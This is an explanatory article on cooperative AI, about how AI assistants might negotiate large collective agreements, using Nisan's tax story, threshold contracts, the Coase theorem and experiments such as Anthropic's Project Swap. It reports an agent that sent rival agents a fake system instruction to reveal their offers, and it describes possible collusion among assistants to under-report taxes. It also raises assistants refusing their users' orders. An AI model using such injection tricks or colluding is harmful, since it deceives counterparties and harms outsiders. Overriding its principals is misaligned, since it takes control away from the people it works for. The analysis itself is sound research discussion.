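# Cooperative AI: how AI agents could coordinate on large collective agreements, and what would make that safe

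## What would a large agreement between AI assistants be?

A large agreement between AI assistants would be a single deal that binds many people or organisations. Software agents, each acting for one party, would negotiate and sign it. People already attempt such deals over fishing quotas, emissions or the upkeep of a shared road. They often fail because talking to everyone takes time and each party would rather leave the burden to the rest. Assistants that can negotiate quickly and bind themselves to what they sign might succeed more often. Cooperative AI, the field that studies this possibility, draws on game theory, economics and machine learning.

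The fullest description of such a deal is a short story, *April 15, 2040*, which Nisan posted on the online forum LessWrong on May 4, 2021. Its title refers to the day American tax returns are due.

In a hypothetical example, an AI assistant that found clever ways to shrink a taxpayer's bill in earlier years may not manage any evasion this year. The tax authority has concluded that it cannot keep up with AI-assisted fraud, even with its own AI auditors, so it has offered a deal. Taxpayers promise to stop cheating, the authority promises not to prosecute past fraud, and Congress promises to keep tax rates reasonable. The deal takes effect only if 90% of the taxpayers in each tax bracket sign.

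The taxpayer looks for a way out, and the assistant spends most of the story explaining why each attempt would fail. The taxpayer asks why they should sign if the deal can do without 10% of people. The assistant answers that the count will land very close to 90%, so this one signature will probably decide whether the deal goes through. The taxpayer asks to be among the 10% who stay out, and the assistant will try to arrange it, but the odds are only one in ten. Having a stronger assistant than the neighbours doesn't improve those odds, because the assistants negotiate under rules that put smarter agents on an equal footing with dumber ones. People with weaker assistants would never have accepted other rules. The taxpayer can't sign and then cheat, because the assistant can only sign by committing itself never to break the agreement, even on its user's orders, and the signature proves that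 commitment. Nor can the taxpayer sign and then take the return to a different assistant, because a signed copy of this year's return is submitted with the agreement.

The taxpayer then questions the terms of the deal, first asking whether the collapse of the government would really be so bad. The assistant replies that it could go either way, but the risks of a revolution outweigh the benefits, and any successor government will collect taxes too. The taxpayer asks whether Congress could offer them a lower rate as a reward for honesty. The assistant answers that Congress does not want to reward lawbreaking, and voters would resent the special treatment. Finally, the taxpayer asks whether their bracket could pay less and the others more. The assistant says that every group wants that, so small coalitions would compete and none would win, while the proposed deal has a chance because it includes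 nearly everyone. The taxpayer gives in and signs.

In a note below the story, Nisan adds that the assistants had done most of the negotiating before this conversation began, and that 90% of users will almost certainly sign. The taxpayer can therefore ask questions but can't change the deal, only accept or reject it. Nisan calls the story a happy one because everyone ends up better off and the terms are fair, but admits to not knowing how to define fairness here or whether it is the right aim.

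Readers of *April 15, 2040* raised other objections. One doubted that tax fraud is clear-cut enough for a person to promise to give it up, since part of the practice is keeping it deniable. Another pointed out that taxpayers who can coordinate on this scale could demand much more from Congress than reasonable rates.

The plot rests on five claims, none of them obvious:

- Agreement is reachable. A whole country's assistants settle on one text, and enough people sign it although each would prefer to be among the 10%.
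- The assistant knows its user. It judges on the taxpayer's behalf that the deal is a good one and that a revolution is not worth the risk.
- The footing is equal. A commenter asked what would stop a smarter agent from winning more for its user, and the story contains no mechanism that would.
- Promises hold. Somebody has found a way to prove that a piece of software will keep its word, and users accept an assistant that will refuse an order (a safety problem in its own right, as Nisan and several readers saw).
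- The result is fair and safe, including for people who did not sign and for everyone who has to live with the deal later.

### The basic terms

Suppose Ana asks her assistant to sell a used bicycle, and Ben asks his to buy one. Ana and Ben are the *principals*. A principal is the person, company or government that an agent acts for. The *protocol* is the set of rules for the negotiation. Under one possible protocol, Ben's assistant makes the first offer, each side may make up to three offers, and the sale is final when one side accepts.

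Ana won't sell her bicycle for less than $150, and Ben will pay up to $200. Any price in between leaves both better off. Their *surplus*, the total they gain compared with having no deal, is $50 whatever the price. The price only determines how they divide it. At $160, Ana gains $10 and Ben gains $40. Their *disagreement point* is the outcome if the talks fail, in which Ana keeps the bicycle and Ben keeps his money. If a third person offers Ana $180, the disagreement point changes because she can now sell to that person instead. She will no longer accept less than $180 from Ben, and the surplus she and Ben can share falls to $20.

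The same calculation works for any number of parties. Let uᵢ be the value, in money, of the deal to party i, and dᵢ the value of what that party has without it. The surplus is the sum of all the differences uᵢ − dᵢ. A self-interested party has reason to accept only if its own difference is not negative, so even a deal with an enormous surplus can be one that some people should refuse unless the winners compensate them. In the tax story, the disagreement point is the collapse of the government, and the assistant concedes that its user might be better off after a collapse, so the taxpayer had good reason to ask about it.

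Ben's limit of $200 is *private information*, meaning that he knows it but Ana's assistant cannot check it. He gains by pretending that it is lower. If both sides exaggerate too much, the sale falls through even though both would have gained from it. Agents can also be tricked into revealing such secrets. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes a competition with more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents. One successful entrant sent its opponents a fake system instruction to list their offers from opening to best and final, and assured them that the other side would not see the answer.

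A sale between two people can't have a *free rider*, someone who benefits from an agreement without contributing to it, because Ben doesn't get the bicycle unless he pays. But suppose ten households live on a private road, a repair costs $2,000, and each household would gain $300 from it. The surplus is $1,000. If nine households split the bill, they pay about $222 each and still come out ahead, while the tenth uses the repaired road for free. Every household would prefer to be the tenth, but if they all refuse to pay, the road won't be repaired.

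One remedy is a *threshold agreement*, the device in the tax story, which binds its signers only if enough people sign. Economists call it an assurance contract. If the households agree that nobody pays until nine have signed, no signer risks paying for a repair that never happens. When eight have signed, the next household is *pivotal*, meaning that whether the deal takes effect depends on its signature. Governments use the device too. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, in which American states pledge their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote, provided that enough other states do the same.

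A *commitment* is a restriction on one's own later choices that others can rely on. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of a driver who blocks the cars behind while waiting for a parking space. The driver would let the others pass if they could commit to not taking the space, but they can't, so everyone waits. *Corrigibility* is an AI's readiness to accept correction, overruling or shutdown from the people responsible for it. If a user tells an assistant to stop halfway through booking a flight, a corrigible assistant stops, even if it has concluded that the flight is a bargain.

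### Haggling, voting and teamwork

Most of what is called AI negotiation today is haggling between two parties. MIT Sloan reports that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use agents to handle supplier deals. Since November 2026, companies have also been able to give agents a budget and rules for buying software on Amazon's cloud marketplace (Shao, 2026, *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously*), though these agents don't yet bargain. For private individuals, negotiation by agents is still mostly a forecast. In October, *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* (Loupia, 2026) said that agents may soon haggle over a second-hand bicycle, and in December, *When Agents Meet* (Venkit, Wu and colleagues, 2026) described an assistant contacting three car dealerships as a near-future scenario.

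Adding more parties makes agreement a different kind of problem. In a two-party sale, each side has a veto and nobody else to team up with. Once a third party joins, Dafoe and colleagues observe, some pair can usually gain by working together, even if only against the third. Among n parties there are 2ⁿ − n − 1 possible coalitions of two or more, which is one for two parties, 1,013 for ten and over a million for twenty. Any of these coalitions might prefer its own side deal, so the assistant in the story has to explain what would happen to small coalitions of taxpayers.

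A collective agreement also differs from a vote in that it binds only the people who sign it. The 10% who stay out of the tax deal have promised nothing, though ordinary tax law still applies to them. Negotiators write the options themselves and can give way on one point in exchange for another, while voters choose among options somebody else has drafted, and their votes count equally however much they have at stake. In practice, a deal that nine people in ten have signed may leave the tenth with very little choice, much as a losing vote would.

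Agents that work as a team for one owner are a different case. Dafoe and colleagues call coordination between an agent and its owner vertical, and they call coordination horizontal when it is among several principals whose wishes all matter. Teams can fail badly even without a conflict of interests. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had one manager agent and eight coding agents, all running on the same model, build a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both on the data supplied. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, programs written by teams caught about 59 percentage points fewer of the cases than programs written by a single agent. With the less capable Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about one point.

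The researchers attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents kept to their own part of the job, and often nobody tested the whole or acted on the results. The most reliable fix was to put one agent in charge of safety and have the manager write a safety specification. This works because the whole team has the same owner. Among assistants with different principals, putting one in charge would only lead to a dispute over whose assistant it should be.

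### Cooperative AI as a field

Researchers had studied automated negotiation since the 1990s, but the field owes its present name and outline to the paper by Dafoe and colleagues, who worked at Oxford, DeepMind and the University of Waterloo. They wrote a first draft in August 2019 and prepared the paper for a workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in December 2020. Part of the paper criticizes machine learning for its focus on pure conflict. The discipline became famous for chess, Go and poker, two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, so the players have no reason to cooperate. Most situations in life are different. Even the simplest strategic situations, with two players and two options each, come in 144 distinct forms, and in the overwhelming majority the players have some interest in common. Yet by a rough keyword count in the paper, 10–15% of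 machine-learning papers' citations of multi-agent work went to studies of pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics.

They proposed to study four things that cooperation needs: understanding what others want and believe, communicating with them, making commitments, and building institutions, from informal norms to legal systems. They took the agents' preferences as given, and so largely left to others the question of whether an AI wants what its owner wants. That is a sensible way to divide up research, but it is harder to maintain for assistants that sign agreements on people's behalf, since even a well-negotiated deal is worth little to someone whose assistant misunderstood what they wanted.

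On the same day that Nisan posted the tax story, a commentary in *Nature* announced the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity with an initial $15 million from the Center on Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit. In February 2025 the foundation published *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025), a long survey of what can go wrong when many AI agents interact. It sorts the failures by whether the agents have the same goals and whether anyone wants them to cooperate.

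*Miscoordination* is failure among agents with the same goal. Researchers trained one model on American driving rules, under which cars pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. The two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without this training failed in 2 of 40.

The survey uses *conflict* broadly, to mean any case in which agents with partly different goals, hostile or not, settle on one outcome when another would have made someone better off and nobody worse off. Hammond and colleagues cite a 2024 test by Piatti and colleagues in which language models shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the best models overused the resource until it collapsed in nearly half the cases.

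*Collusion* is cooperation that should not happen, typically because it harms outsiders. After German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms, margins rose by 28% in local markets with two competitors.

The driving and fishing results come from models that are several generations old. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as agents get better at communicating and at reasoning about each other. They make no such forecast for conflict and collusion, where the problem is the agents' goals and more capable agents may do more harm. The tax story could end in conflict, if the assistants fail to close a deal that would have left everyone better off, or in collusion, if they use the same protocol and the same unbreakable signatures to agree that all their users will under-report by a fifth. In the collusion case, the tax authority, which is outside the agreement, loses revenue.

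## Would cheap negotiation be enough for large groups to agree?

Much of the optimism about large agreements between AI assistants goes back to an argument that the economist Ronald Coase published in 1960. Suppose a factory's smoke costs the laundry next door $10,000 a year, and a filter would cost the factory $6,000 a year. If the laundry has a right to clean air, the factory will buy the filter. If the factory has a right to make smoke, the laundry can offer it $8,000 a year to use one, which leaves each of them $2,000 better off. The factory installs the filter in both cases, and the law only determines who pays for it.

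According to the Coase theorem, parties will find every deal that has a surplus if their rights are clear, bargaining takes no time, effort or money, and they can hold each other to what they agree. Economists still argue about how to state the theorem and where it applies, as Medema recounts in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty* (2020).

Coase thought that real bargaining has costs. They are almost zero between two neighbours, but when a factory bargains with ten thousand households, somebody has to find them all, learn how much the smoke harms each one, write a contract and check that everyone keeps it. The costs of doing this can easily exceed the surplus from an agreement.

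### Bargaining at almost no cost

The optimistic argument for AI agents has three premises:

- Parties who can bargain for free, and can rely on the result, find every deal that has a surplus.
- Large groups miss such deals today because bargaining is expensive.
- AI agents will make bargaining cheap.

There are good reasons to expect AI agents to make negotiation cheap. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues point out in *The Coasean Singularity* that agents could learn prices, negotiate, and write and monitor contracts at very little cost. Because an agent uses only computing power and doesn't run out of patience as people do, it could start bargaining over a summer rental a year and a half ahead, with many landlords at once. But these economists don't promise that markets will work better as a result. When AI makes it almost free to send a tailored job application, employers receive far too many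 and find it harder to pick the right person.

Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* in a personal capacity, makes the boldest case for cheap negotiation. In one example, the agent of a family whose child has asthma broadcasts a high price for driving a diesel truck down their street. The truck's agent works out whether to pay the family and its neighbours or take another route. In another example, ten thousand residents form a coalition in a nanosecond and tell a factory what it must pay to pollute. Work that costs $10,000 in legal fees today might cost pennies. Krier still wants a state to run the courts, decide democratically who starts with which rights, and ban things too dangerous to put a price on, such as engineered pathogens.

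The British government is funding a version of this idea through its Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which has put nearly £50 million behind *Scaling Trust*, a programme to build tools that let agents make deals securely on people's behalf. Obadia (2026), who wrote the programme's thesis, argues that AI is "collapsing" the costs Coase described. In early 2027, ARIA plans to open the Arena, a site in Britain where agents will run small organisations that trade, make payments and sell real products. The tools are mostly for security, such as cryptography that lets one agent check what another has done. ARIA dropped game theory as a core part of the research when it revised the thesis in February 2026.

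That may be a mistake, because the premise about why large groups fail to agree is the weak one. Faster negotiation doesn't stop people from overstating their losses or leaving others to pay. In Krier's example, diesel fumes reach every house on the street, so the truck driver has to agree a price with every household. Each household does better by asking for more than the fumes cost it, as long as the truck still comes. If they all do this, the driver takes the longer route, despite being willing to pay for the actual harm. If the neighbours instead tried to buy the driver an electric truck together, each would prefer the others to pay.

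### Hiding what a deal is worth

Suppose now that the households on the private road value a repair differently. The repair costs $150 per household. Each household is equally likely to value it at $300 or $100, and only that household knows which. The average value is $200, so in a large group the repair is almost certain to be worth its cost. The households have to raise the money themselves, and each can veto the plan.

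A household that gains $100 won't agree to pay more than $100. The others would have to pay about $200 each to make up the difference, and they would still come out $100 ahead. But they have no reason to admit that they value the road so highly. The economist Paul Samuelson wrote in 1954 that it is "in the selfish interest of each person to give false signals" (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer*, 2026).

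A household may report its gain honestly because understating it could stop the repair from going ahead. In a group of ten, a single report can change the decision up to a quarter of the time. If a household would gain $300 from the repair, lying puts up to $74 of its expected gain at risk, so a well-designed scheme can charge it up to that much extra for telling the truth. Among a million households, one report changes the decision less than once in a thousand times, and both the risk and the possible extra charge fall to about 24 cents.

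For this example it is possible to calculate the best result that any scheme could achieve, however well its designer chose the charges and the rule for going ahead:

| Households | Chance that the repair is worth its cost | Chance that it happens under the best scheme |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 49% |
| 30 | 99.7% | 21% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 1.6% |

Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, proved that this happens in general. As the group grows, the probability that it agrees to a worthwhile project goes to zero. Their result depends on a few conditions:

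- Everyone must consent, so nobody accepts terms under which they expect to lose.
- The group pays for the project itself, with no outside subsidy.
- People's gains are private information, and one person's gain reveals nothing about another's.
- Some people may gain less than their share of the cost, or even lose.
- The total cost rises in proportion to the size of the group.

*Strength in Numbers* (Xi and Xie, 2021) studies groups of n people in which someone may place no value on the project, and finds that the most money a voluntary scheme can collect grows like √n. If the cost grows more slowly than that, a large group can still pay for the project almost every time. A piece of software costs the same to write for a thousand users as for a million, so a million users could plausibly fund it. Taxes, emissions cuts and fishing limits are different because each additional member has something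 to give up. When the group grows a hundredfold, so does the cost, but the amount people will admit they are willing to pay grows only tenfold.

The pessimistic result also holds under some other assumptions. *The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information* (Lehrer and Neeman, 2000) allows people to know a good deal about their neighbours and little about strangers. It finds that when a scheme treats everyone alike, the outcome in a very large group stops depending on what the members want, so either nothing changes or somebody is made worse off against their will. *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms* (Kambhampati, 2026) considers a profit-making supplier who plans for the worst case instead of relying on statistics about the public. In a large group, this supplier is likely to deliver the project only when nearly everyone values it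 highly.

Oil fields show that this can happen in practice. Several landowners often own land above the same field, and they generally agree that running it as a single unit is more efficient than pumping separately. Yet in 1975, more than a century after the first American oil discovery, as many as 60% of the fields in Oklahoma and 80% in Texas were still not fully unified, according to research that Lehrer and Neeman cite. Oil companies could afford lawyers and geologists, so the cost of negotiating probably doesn't fully explain the failure to agree.

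In theory, there is a remedy when people's gains are related. If neighbours tend to agree about the road, a scheme can make each household bet on what the others will report, arranged so that lying loses money on average. Lehrer and Neeman doubted that this could work in a large group, partly because it would be too hard to keep track of what each person believes about every other. AI assistants with detailed records of their users might make this easier. But when people's gains are only weakly related, the bets have to be very large, and a cautious household might refuse to take them.

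To deal with owners who name absurd prices, Krier proposes a bargaining club. Each homeowner privately enters the lowest price they would accept from a developer, and software combines these figures into one offer to sell at a common price. Krier argues that owners then do best to answer honestly, because inflating a figure risks the deal without raising the owner's payout.

This doesn't get around the result. Suppose the lowest prices a hundred owners would accept are spread evenly from zero to $100,000, about $5 million in total, and the developer would pay $7 million. A single price has to be $100,000 to satisfy everyone, and the developer won't pay the resulting $10 million. At $70,000 each, the developer can afford to buy, but thirty owners have to sell for less than they would accept. If the software instead pays each owner the figure they entered, owners can again profit by inflating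 it. Krier's way of dealing with stubborn owners might well work, but it relies on making refusal expensive. Owners would pay a regular fee based on the price they claim, and a coalition that blocks a project would have to compensate the people who lose from the veto.

### Staying away from the table

In Mailath and Postlewaite's setting, anyone who refuses blocks the deal, and so gets no road either. In real life, the others may go ahead without them. Dixit and Olson (2000), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, argued that economists had overlooked this. If a deal is voluntary, people first choose whether to take part, and only those who do then bargain. Dixit and Olson assumed that this bargaining would be efficient, as the Coase theorem predicts, and found that the outcome could still be inefficient.

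The original road example illustrates this point. Ten households each gain $300 from a $2,000 repair, and everybody knows it. Seven households are enough to make the repair worthwhile, so if seven or more come to the meeting, they will agree to it and split the bill. With seven, each pays $286 and nets $14. If an eighth comes, it pays $250 for a repair it would have got for free by staying away.

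The repair can still happen, because if exactly seven households come, none of them wants to leave and none of the other three wants to join. But nothing determines which seven come, and every household would rather be one of the three that stay home. If each household decides alone and comes with the same probability, coming and staying home are equally attractive when that probability is about 11%. Seven or more households then show up about twice in 100,000 attempts.

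Dixit and Olson found that outcomes could range from fully efficient to extremely inefficient, and that the efficient outcome breaks down with even very small transaction costs. This is a problem for the view that cheap negotiation would be enough, because AI assistants may reduce the cost of a deal from thousands of dollars to pennies, but they won't eliminate it.

Coase's example of a factory and a laundry has only two parties, so it doesn't show the difficulty of getting a larger group to agree. In the model in *Confining the Coase Theorem* (Paltseva and Ellingsen), two parties always reach an efficient deal, but in some situations larger groups don't when participation is voluntary. Being able to keep outsiders from using the project doesn't always help. *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem* (Ellingsen and Paltseva, 2011) gives examples in which someone profits by letting others build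 a facility and negotiating for access afterwards.

People are most tempted to stay out of an agreement when its benefit is moral. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) is about things that many people want for moral reasons, such as less poverty in distant countries or an end to factory farming. Organisers can't charge people for being glad that a famine is over, as they could charge for entry to a swimming pool.

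Large groups could gain a great deal from agreeing. Forethought, a research organisation, imagines a million people who each own a galaxy. Each cares a thousand times more about a private project than about a good that everybody values. Without an agreement, they all spend everything on their private projects. If they all switched to the shared good, each would get a million times as much of it as they could buy alone, and so be a thousand times better off by their own standards. This assumes that people decide what to spend on by how much value they get for it. Some people give a fixed share of their income to good causes whatever it achieves, and a collective agreement wouldn't change how much they give.

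Forethought's researchers had expected voluntary contracts to let large groups agree, since advanced AI should remove transaction costs and make promises credible. They now think free riding would persist despite both improvements, and they favour taxation instead. Much of their case rests on a model of threshold agreements.

### How a threshold agreement works

Under a threshold agreement, signers don't pay unless enough people sign, but each of them can still hope that enough others will pay without them. *Participation and the Provision of Discrete Public Goods* (Thomas Palfrey and Howard Rosenthal, 1984) analyzes this game.

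Let T be the number of signatures needed, B what the deal is worth to each person, and c what it costs a signer to keep it. Anyone deciding whether to sign faces three possible situations:

| How many others sign | Result of signing | Result of staying out |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than T − 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Exactly T − 1 | B − c | 0 |
| T or more | B − c | B |

Signing helps only in the middle row, where the person is pivotal. In the bottom row it wastes c. It is therefore worth signing only if

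P(exactly T − 1 others sign) × B > P(at least T − 1 others sign) × c.

Suppose the deal goes through with this person's signature. Signing benefits them only if the chance that the deal would have failed without it is greater than c/B. If the deal is worth four times what it costs them, that chance must be more than one in four.

One stable outcome is that exactly T people sign, since the agreement would fail if any one of them withdrew. Another is that nobody signs, because a single signature would achieve nothing. Crowdfunding sites such as Kickstarter use the same contract, and Marginal Revolution's *Better Crowdfunding* (2021) notes that good projects still fail there because people expect each other not to contribute.

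*The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) proposes a contract designed to remove the outcome in which nobody signs. The entrepreneur organising the project promises a bonus to everyone who signs if too few people do. In an example from Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017), the project is worth $100 to a person whose share of the cost is $80. If the bonus were $5 and everyone's signature were needed, this person would gain $20 by signing if all the others signed, and $5 if somebody else refused. Refusing would gain them nothing in either case. Signing is therefore a dominant choice, meaning that it is better whatever the others do.

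The idea has worked well in laboratory experiments. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, paid the bonus only to early contributors, and more projects reached their target. A later experiment, described in Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026), tested owners who could earn more by holding out. A sale went ahead only if the number of owners who agreed to sell reached a threshold. By the second half of the sessions, owners sold 35% more often with the bonus than without it and reached the threshold nearly twice as often.

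These results are encouraging for a street or a small town, but they come from laboratory groups small enough that each person has a real chance of deciding whether the deal succeeds. When a million people take part and only 90% have to sign, the bonus gives each person much less reason to sign. Forethought points out that the bonus is paid only when the deal fails, so someone who hopes to benefit while others pay has as much reason to stay out as before. A larger bonus also costs the organiser more. A forum post, *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, calculates that when the organiser doesn't know how much each person values the project, the profit grows only with the square root of the number of people. Xi and Xie found the same limit. In both cases, the cause is that one person's signature matters less as the group grows.

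Forethought also calculated how often an ordinary threshold agreement would succeed if 90% of people had to sign and each decided without knowing the others' choices. With a thousand people and a benefit worth nine times the cost, each person signs with probability 89.5%, and the deal goes through about a third of the time. Among 100 million people, a deal worth $90,000 to each person for a $1 payment succeeds 99% of the time, but one worth $900 for the same payment succeeds about once in 100,000 attempts.

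### Would one taxpayer's signature matter?

The assistant in *April 15, 2040* tells its user that their signature will probably decide whether the tax deal goes through. Whether that is true depends on how the other signers come to sign.

Suppose there are a million taxpayers, 900,000 must sign, and each signs independently with probability 0.9. A taxpayer is pivotal if exactly 899,999 of the others sign. The number of signatures has a standard deviation of √(1,000,000 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 300, so the chance that a given taxpayer is pivotal is about 1/(300 × √(2π)), or one in 750.

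Suppose a government collapse would cost each person $20,000 and paying tax honestly costs each person $5,000. Signing prevents the collapse once in 750 cases, so it is worth about $27 on average to the signer. The deal goes through about half the time, and the signer then has to pay $5,000 in tax that they would otherwise have evaded, so signing costs about $2,500 on average. A self-interested taxpayer would refuse to sign unless a collapse would cost each person nearly $1.9 million.

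One in 750 is also the highest possible chance that a single signature decides the outcome when people sign independently. If each person signs with probability 0.91, the deal is practically certain to pass with thousands of signatures to spare, and at 0.89 it is practically certain to fail. The outcome is no better once people adjust to each other, because with these costs, signing and staying out become equally attractive when everyone signs with probability 0.871. The count is then about 29,000 signatures short on average and rarely strays more than a few hundred from that average, so the deal never happens.

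AI assistants might not decide independently. Many would run on the same model and reason alike, so a taxpayer whose assistant declines could expect many others to decline too. Forethought discusses a form of this reasoning, called evidential cooperation, for civilisations too far apart ever to communicate. Such reasoning removes the temptation to free ride for anyone who treats their own choice as evidence of what similar agents will do. Others would object that the choice doesn't cause anyone else to sign, so staying out is still in a taxpayer's own interest. A developer could also simply set one policy for 200,000 assistants. That policy could well determine whether the agreement succeeds, but then the developer would be making the decision instead of the taxpayers.

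The story's assistants instead negotiate beforehand. Suppose they settle exactly which 900,000 people will sign. Each of those people is then pivotal, because the agreement collapses if any one of them refuses. Refusing would save that person $5,000, but the collapse would cost them $20,000, so signing is the better choice and the assistant's claim is true.

Such a deal fails if even one signature is missing. The threshold was 90% so that the agreement could survive some people refusing, forgetting or dying before the deadline, but the assistants have used that whole margin to let people benefit without signing. If they line up a few hundred spare signers, the deal no longer depends on any one person's signature, so every signer has a reason to drop out.

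Somebody also has to choose the 100,000 people who pay nothing. Each free place is worth $5,000, so people would be competing for $500 million in total. An assistant could announce that its user will never sign and leave the others to find a replacement. This works if one person does it, but the deal fails if more than 100,000 do.

A lottery is the obvious answer, and it would explain why the taxpayer in the story has a one-in-ten chance of staying out. Everyone enters, a tenth win free places, and each person can expect to gain $20,000 − 0.9 × $5,000 = $15,500. But the lottery has to be binding before the draw. Otherwise, someone who loses can refuse to sign and wait for a winner to sign instead. A winner would have reason to do so, since a collapse would cost them far more than signing. Everyone who enters therefore has to promise to sign if they lose, and the assistants need a way to make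 that promise believable.

Commitments make the free places easier to share out, but they don't give everyone a reason to enter the lottery. Anyone who doesn't enter can't lose, so if the lottery will go ahead without them, they do best by staying out. The organisers could cancel the lottery unless all million people enter, so that it depended on every one of them. But if each person has even one chance in 100,000 of failing to enter, for whatever reason, the lottery will go ahead only about once in 22,000 attempts.

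### Proof and compulsion

If people hide what a deal is worth to them, assistants might be able to prove it. The post on scaling laws suggests that advanced AI could do better than past organisers because it could predict what people want and agents could let others read their code. In the road example, a household that gains only $100 would be glad to prove it, since proof would lower its bill. The others could then conclude that any household offering no proof gains $300. They could charge that household about $200, and it would still be better off accepting. If such proof were possible, it would remove the private information on which Mailath and Postlewaite's result depends.

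What a person values is harder to prove than their bank balance, though. An assistant could show that it had worked out a figure honestly from the records it holds, but its user chooses what it sees. A user who expects to be asked to pay for a road has a reason to hide from it how often they drive there. Forethought also imagines people altering their own minds to stop caring about a shared good, so that they could truthfully say they don't value it and decline to pay. Organisers could respond by promising never to go ahead unless everyone who once cared takes part, but then organisers and participants would race to commit themselves first.

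Proof also doesn't stop people from staying away. In Dixit and Olson's version of the road example, nobody has private information, yet three households still have an incentive to stay at home. Repeated talks might help. According to *Dynamic bargaining with voluntary participation and externalities* (2022), an efficient outcome is possible if the parties keep renegotiating until everyone has joined, and AI assistants could get through many rounds very quickly. But other outcomes are also possible, and people who expect another round have less to lose by holding out in this one.

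Compulsion is the more dependable answer, and Dixit and Olson outlined a form of it that restores efficiency. The terms can depend on majority approval rather than being dictated by one person. *Mechanism Design by a Politician* (2024) analyses a politician who needs only a majority to approve a public project. Because the politician can impose the terms on some people without their consent, the project can be larger than it would be under unanimity, which makes it inefficiently small. Forethought similarly prefers a government that taxes everyone and spends the money on what they vote for, while admitting that some people will pay for things they don't value. Assistants could still help a great deal by working out what people want and drafting terms that few would vote against. The outvoted minority would need protection, both to prevent harm and to keep the agreement efficient.

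The taxpayers in *April 15, 2040* can't use this solution. A government that can no longer force people to pay their taxes can't force them to sign an agreement either. Countries negotiating over emissions are in much the same position, since no government has authority over them.

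## How well can an AI assistant represent the person it bargains for?

The calculations so far assumed that each assistant knows what a deal is worth to its user. In the road example, each household's gain was a known figure, either $300 or $100. Real people rarely have such a figure ready, so an assistant has to estimate one from what its user says and any records it can read.

### From a person to a bargaining position

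In *Project Deal*, a market experiment by Anthropic, the company's AI model Claude first interviewed each participant, asking what they wanted to sell, at what price, and how they wanted to haggle. The answers became the standing instructions for that person's agent, which then traded without further human help.

If Ana sells her bicycle this way, the interview captures only what she thinks to mention. She may say $150 because a friend got that much for a similar bicycle, and forget to say that she needs hers until Friday.

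The assistant has to infer any preferences Ana hasn't stated. If Ben offers $170 in two instalments, or $140 in cash tonight, Ana's figure of $150 doesn't settle whether she would accept. The assistant can guess from her old messages or from what most sellers prefer, though the second method works badly for anyone with unusual wishes. A collective agreement leaves far more to guess, because it can involve trade-offs that few people have considered, such as how much risk of revolution they would accept for a lower tax bill.

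Ana can also limit the assistant's authority, for example by forbidding any sale below $150. A tight limit rules out some good deals, such as Ben's offer of $140 tonight if she is moving abroad tomorrow, while a loose one leaves the assistant to decide things she would rather decide herself. A price limit also doesn't restrict how the assistant bargains, and Ana may not have thought to tell it not to lie about the brakes.

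Either the assistant or Ana then has to accept an offer. If the assistant does, Ana has to live with its wrong guesses. An assistant that compares fifty offers and takes the one that looks best will often take one it has overrated, because overrating an offer makes it more likely to rank first. If Ana decides, she can catch such mistakes, but she may also turn down a good deal.

### A market for books

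Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) measured how much an assistant learns from a short interview. Employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away and spent about five minutes telling Claude what they like to read. Each then sent an agent onto an open trading floor to pitch the book and negotiate trades with the other agents. According to Colliander's *AI ska förhandla din lön* (2026), 201 employees took part.

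Participants also ranked ten books themselves, so that Anthropic could compare each agent's ranking with its user's. For any two books, the two rankings agreed on which was better 61% of the time. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short chat, and it probably is, but guessing would give 50%. Ten books make 45 pairs, so the typical agent matched its user on 27 or 28 of them, about five more than guessing would.

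If people's liking for the books and the agents' guesses both follow bell curves, agreement on 61% of pairs corresponds to a correlation of about 0.34. By this rough calculation, if an agent could take home whichever of the ten books it thought best, its user would on average get about a third of the improvement over a random book that a perfectly informed agent could deliver.

Anthropic found that the market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about their users, and much less because of how they bargained. This weakens the case that easier negotiation will lead to large agreements, because more bargaining can't correct an agent's wrong idea of what its user wants. Longer interviews might help, and so might access to years of purchase records and messages, if users agree to share them.

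Half of the agents had instructions to be ruthless, and the other half had instructions to help everyone get a book they liked. According to *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, some of the cooperative agents accepted lower-ranked books so that every agent could bring one home. The ruthless agents did better, but only by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Anthropic also re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. Switching from Haiku, the company's cheapest model, to the more powerful Opus improved an agent's result by about 0.12, six times as much as instructions to be ruthless did.

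All the participants worked for one company, and they risked nothing worse than getting a dull book. Ruthless bargaining might work better among strangers negotiating over a house, or worse among people who will meet again. The 61% figure probably depends less on the setting, but it may overstate how well an assistant would represent people on harder subjects, since most people find it easier to talk about the books they like than about which clauses of a tax treaty they could accept.

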